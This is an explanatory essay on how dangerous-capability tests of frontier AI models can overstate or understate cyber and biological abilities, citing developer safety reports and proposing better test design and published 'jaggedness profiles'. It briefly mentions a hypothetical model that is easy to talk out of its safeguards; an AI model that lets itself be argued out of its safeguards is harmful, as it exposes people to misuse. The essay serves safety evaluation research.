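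GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking fit a single ordering. GPT-5.3 Codex failed every scenario that GPT-5.5 Thinking failed and two more, and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed all of those and one more. GPT-5.5 Instant does not fit this ordering, because it passed two scenarios that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed but failed one that GPT-5.4 Thinking passed. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Codex each passed ten of the 13 scenarios, but they passed different sets of ten.

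OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity despite the three failures, so it did not conclude from them that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. It also tested the model with more reasoning than users would get. But it wrote that excelling on all three of its sets of cyber tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, which implies that failing to excel on even one set is enough to rule out that rating.

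The biology results in the same document are uneven too. On virology troubleshooting questions, GPT-5.5 Instant beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On questions about correcting errors in widely published laboratory protocols, it fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%. So the model beat the experts only on the questions they found harder. Part of the difference comes from the baselines, since experts who pool their answers usually do better than a typical expert alone. The model may also have scored higher on the protocol questions than on virology. But an evaluator who used the experts' scores as thresholds would have reached opposite conclusions from two tests of similar skills.

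Sometimes a model scores poorly because the test is flawed. Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable overall than Claude Opus 4.6, yet Anthropic found that it did worse than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on an automated test related to the screening of DNA orders. By September, Anthropic had come to doubt that test and planned to retire it. Its automatic grading could reject valid answers and accept ones that wouldn't work.

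### Which way each cause biases a test

The causes of the mismatch don't all push test results in the same direction.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Published exam questions | Overstates ability | The model may remember the answers |
| Obscure facts, with no search tool | Understates ability | A real user could let the model look them up |
| Only tasks that a program can mark | Overstates ability at work that is hard to check | Models practice most on checkable tasks |
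| Pictures, awkward menus or strict answer formats | Understates ability | The model may fail at the format and not the problem |
| Written questions about manual skill | Overstates ability | Good advice still leaves someone to do the work by hand |
| Single steps | Overstates success on long plans | Small error rates add up over many steps |
| No tools, retries or written reasoning | Understates ability | A real user would allow all three |

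One test can have several of these features. The Virology Capabilities Test uses written questions about hands-on work, which overstates a model's ability, and many of the questions include images, which may understate it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Tests also understate a model's ability when it refuses to answer or has a small budget. On a test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant scored just above the experts' 80% when refusals counted as correct and below it when they didn't. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that people working on the RNA design task had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies underestimate the risk when they don't test versions specially trained in the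 dangerous skill.

If a test overstates a model's ability, the developer adds safeguards that a harmless model didn't need, and some biologists and security researchers lose access to a useful tool. If it understates ability, the developer may release a dangerous model. Testers can control most of the features that make a test understate ability. They can type out what is in a picture, supply tools and allow more tries. It is much harder to make a written question measure what someone can do at a laboratory bench.

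### Proxies as cautious upper bounds

A reasonable defense of proxies is that designers can deliberately make them easier than the real task. OpenAI's simulated networks have no defenders to notice and stop an intruder, and none of the clutter that builds up in a network over years of use. A model that can't manage an attack there would presumably do worse on a real, well-defended network. A written test of laboratory knowledge is also easier than laboratory work, because it leaves out the manual part.

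The defense holds if the test removes things that are hard for the model, not just things that are hard for people, and adds no difficulties that a real user wouldn't face. An awkward format, a two-hour limit, or having to work alone can be such a difficulty. For example, if a model gets stuck in a menu that people find easy, a real user can click through it and let the model do the rest.

Developers can also leave a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds in case testers haven't drawn out everything a model can do. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are less advanced, sets its thresholds low because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

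In the invented example, suppose evaluators lower the pass mark so that capable models fail only 2% of the time. This also makes the test easier for models that can't do the harmful step, which now fail only 50% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model can do the step is 0.6 / (0.6 + 35) ≈ 2%, which is far more reassuring than 10%. However, the test now wrongly flags half of the models that can't do the step.

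*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that current tests can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. That is right if an upper bound has to be certain, but a generous test with a wide margin can still show that a dangerous ability is much less likely, and the 2% in the example is useful.

Developers have sometimes acted before they were certain. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra and was pausing any internal work with it that didn't yet meet stricter security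 rules. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

An upper bound on a model's capabilities can also become outdated within months, even if it seemed to leave a generous margin. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

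Evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". These arguments have largely failed for cyberattacks and for known biological weapons, where Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help people who have basic training. They have not failed for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for these weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

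It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, mainly because experts found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. The outside review agrees but points out that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed any independent check.

### How to design better tests

The simplest improvement is to use several proxies that a model would fail for different reasons. In the invented example, one failure leaves a 10% chance that the model can do the harmful step. If capable models failed each proxy independently, a second failure would reduce this to 2.6% and a third to 0.7%. If all the proxies use pictures and the model is bad at pictures, further failures add almost nothing and the chance stays near 10%, so ten similar tests can provide less evidence than three different ones.

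Tests of whole tasks show whether a model can connect the steps. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks with a threshold of 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Whole-task tests can understate a model's ability, whereas single-step tests can overstate it, because one awkward menu near the start can keep the model from reaching later steps it could have done. Testers can help the model past the obstacle and record how it does on the rest.

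Trials with people measure what a person and a model can do together, which matters because each can cover for the other's weaknesses. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the others. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

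The exercise had only five teams, and all of them used the model, so it can't show how much the model helped. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is only their opinion. Larger trials with a control group, like the laboratory trial with novices, are better evidence, though a model can be out of date by the time the results appear.

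Human baselines make a score easier to interpret. Anthropic compared its models on the RNA task with 57 people, many of them strong candidates for jobs in the field, using unpublished data. OpenAI had 12 PhD scientists answer questions about unpublished protocols. But a baseline shows only how a model compares with people on one task, so a model that scores like a cybersecurity apprentice may lack many of an apprentice's other skills.

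Evaluators could measure the ordering for models directly. They would choose a harmless task as similar as possible to the harmful step, test dozens of models on both that task and the proxy, and measure what fraction of the models that can do the harmless task fail the proxy. That estimate would replace the invented 20%. In OpenAI's table, one of the four models that passed the medium scenario (25%) failed the basic one, but four models from one company are far too few for a reliable estimate, and related models tend to share weaknesses. The harmless task would itself be a proxy, so some guesswork would remain.

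As another check, Goemans and colleagues suggest predicting how a model will do in new conditions and then seeing whether the prediction comes true. If evaluators can't predict from a basic scenario how models will do on a medium one, they have little reason to trust a prediction about a real attack.

Most of these changes make failures more informative. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, also wants harder tests that can confirm serious risks. A pass is strong evidence only if models without the dangerous ability almost never pass. If those models passed 2% of the time in the invented example instead of 20%, a pass would raise the chance that a model has the ability from 30% to 94%.

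### Publishing jaggedness profiles

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind want researchers to measure models' jaggedness profiles, which show how far a model is above or below people on each of many tasks. They also want developers to publish these profiles with their models. One model might be very persuasive but often get facts wrong, while another is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safeguards. The two would need different precautions, and a reader could see this at once from their profiles.

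They also argue that safety frameworks pay too much attention to a model's strongest dangerous skills and not enough to its weakest general skills. A complicated attack requires reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge, so a model with one brilliant skill and many weak ones may be unable to carry out the attack alone. Improvement in its weakest skills could therefore be an early warning. But weak skills are reassuring only when a model acts by itself, because a person who uses the model can make up for them.

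A model's full profile is more useful than its jaggedness index for assessing dangerous capabilities. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower index than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher on both tests, so a falling index is not a sign of safety. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how jaggedness relates to real risks.

Even a full profile can't show whether a model that fails one task can do another. But if developers published profiles for many models on the same tasks, outsiders could count how often models fail one task but can do the other, and check a proxy before a company relies on it.
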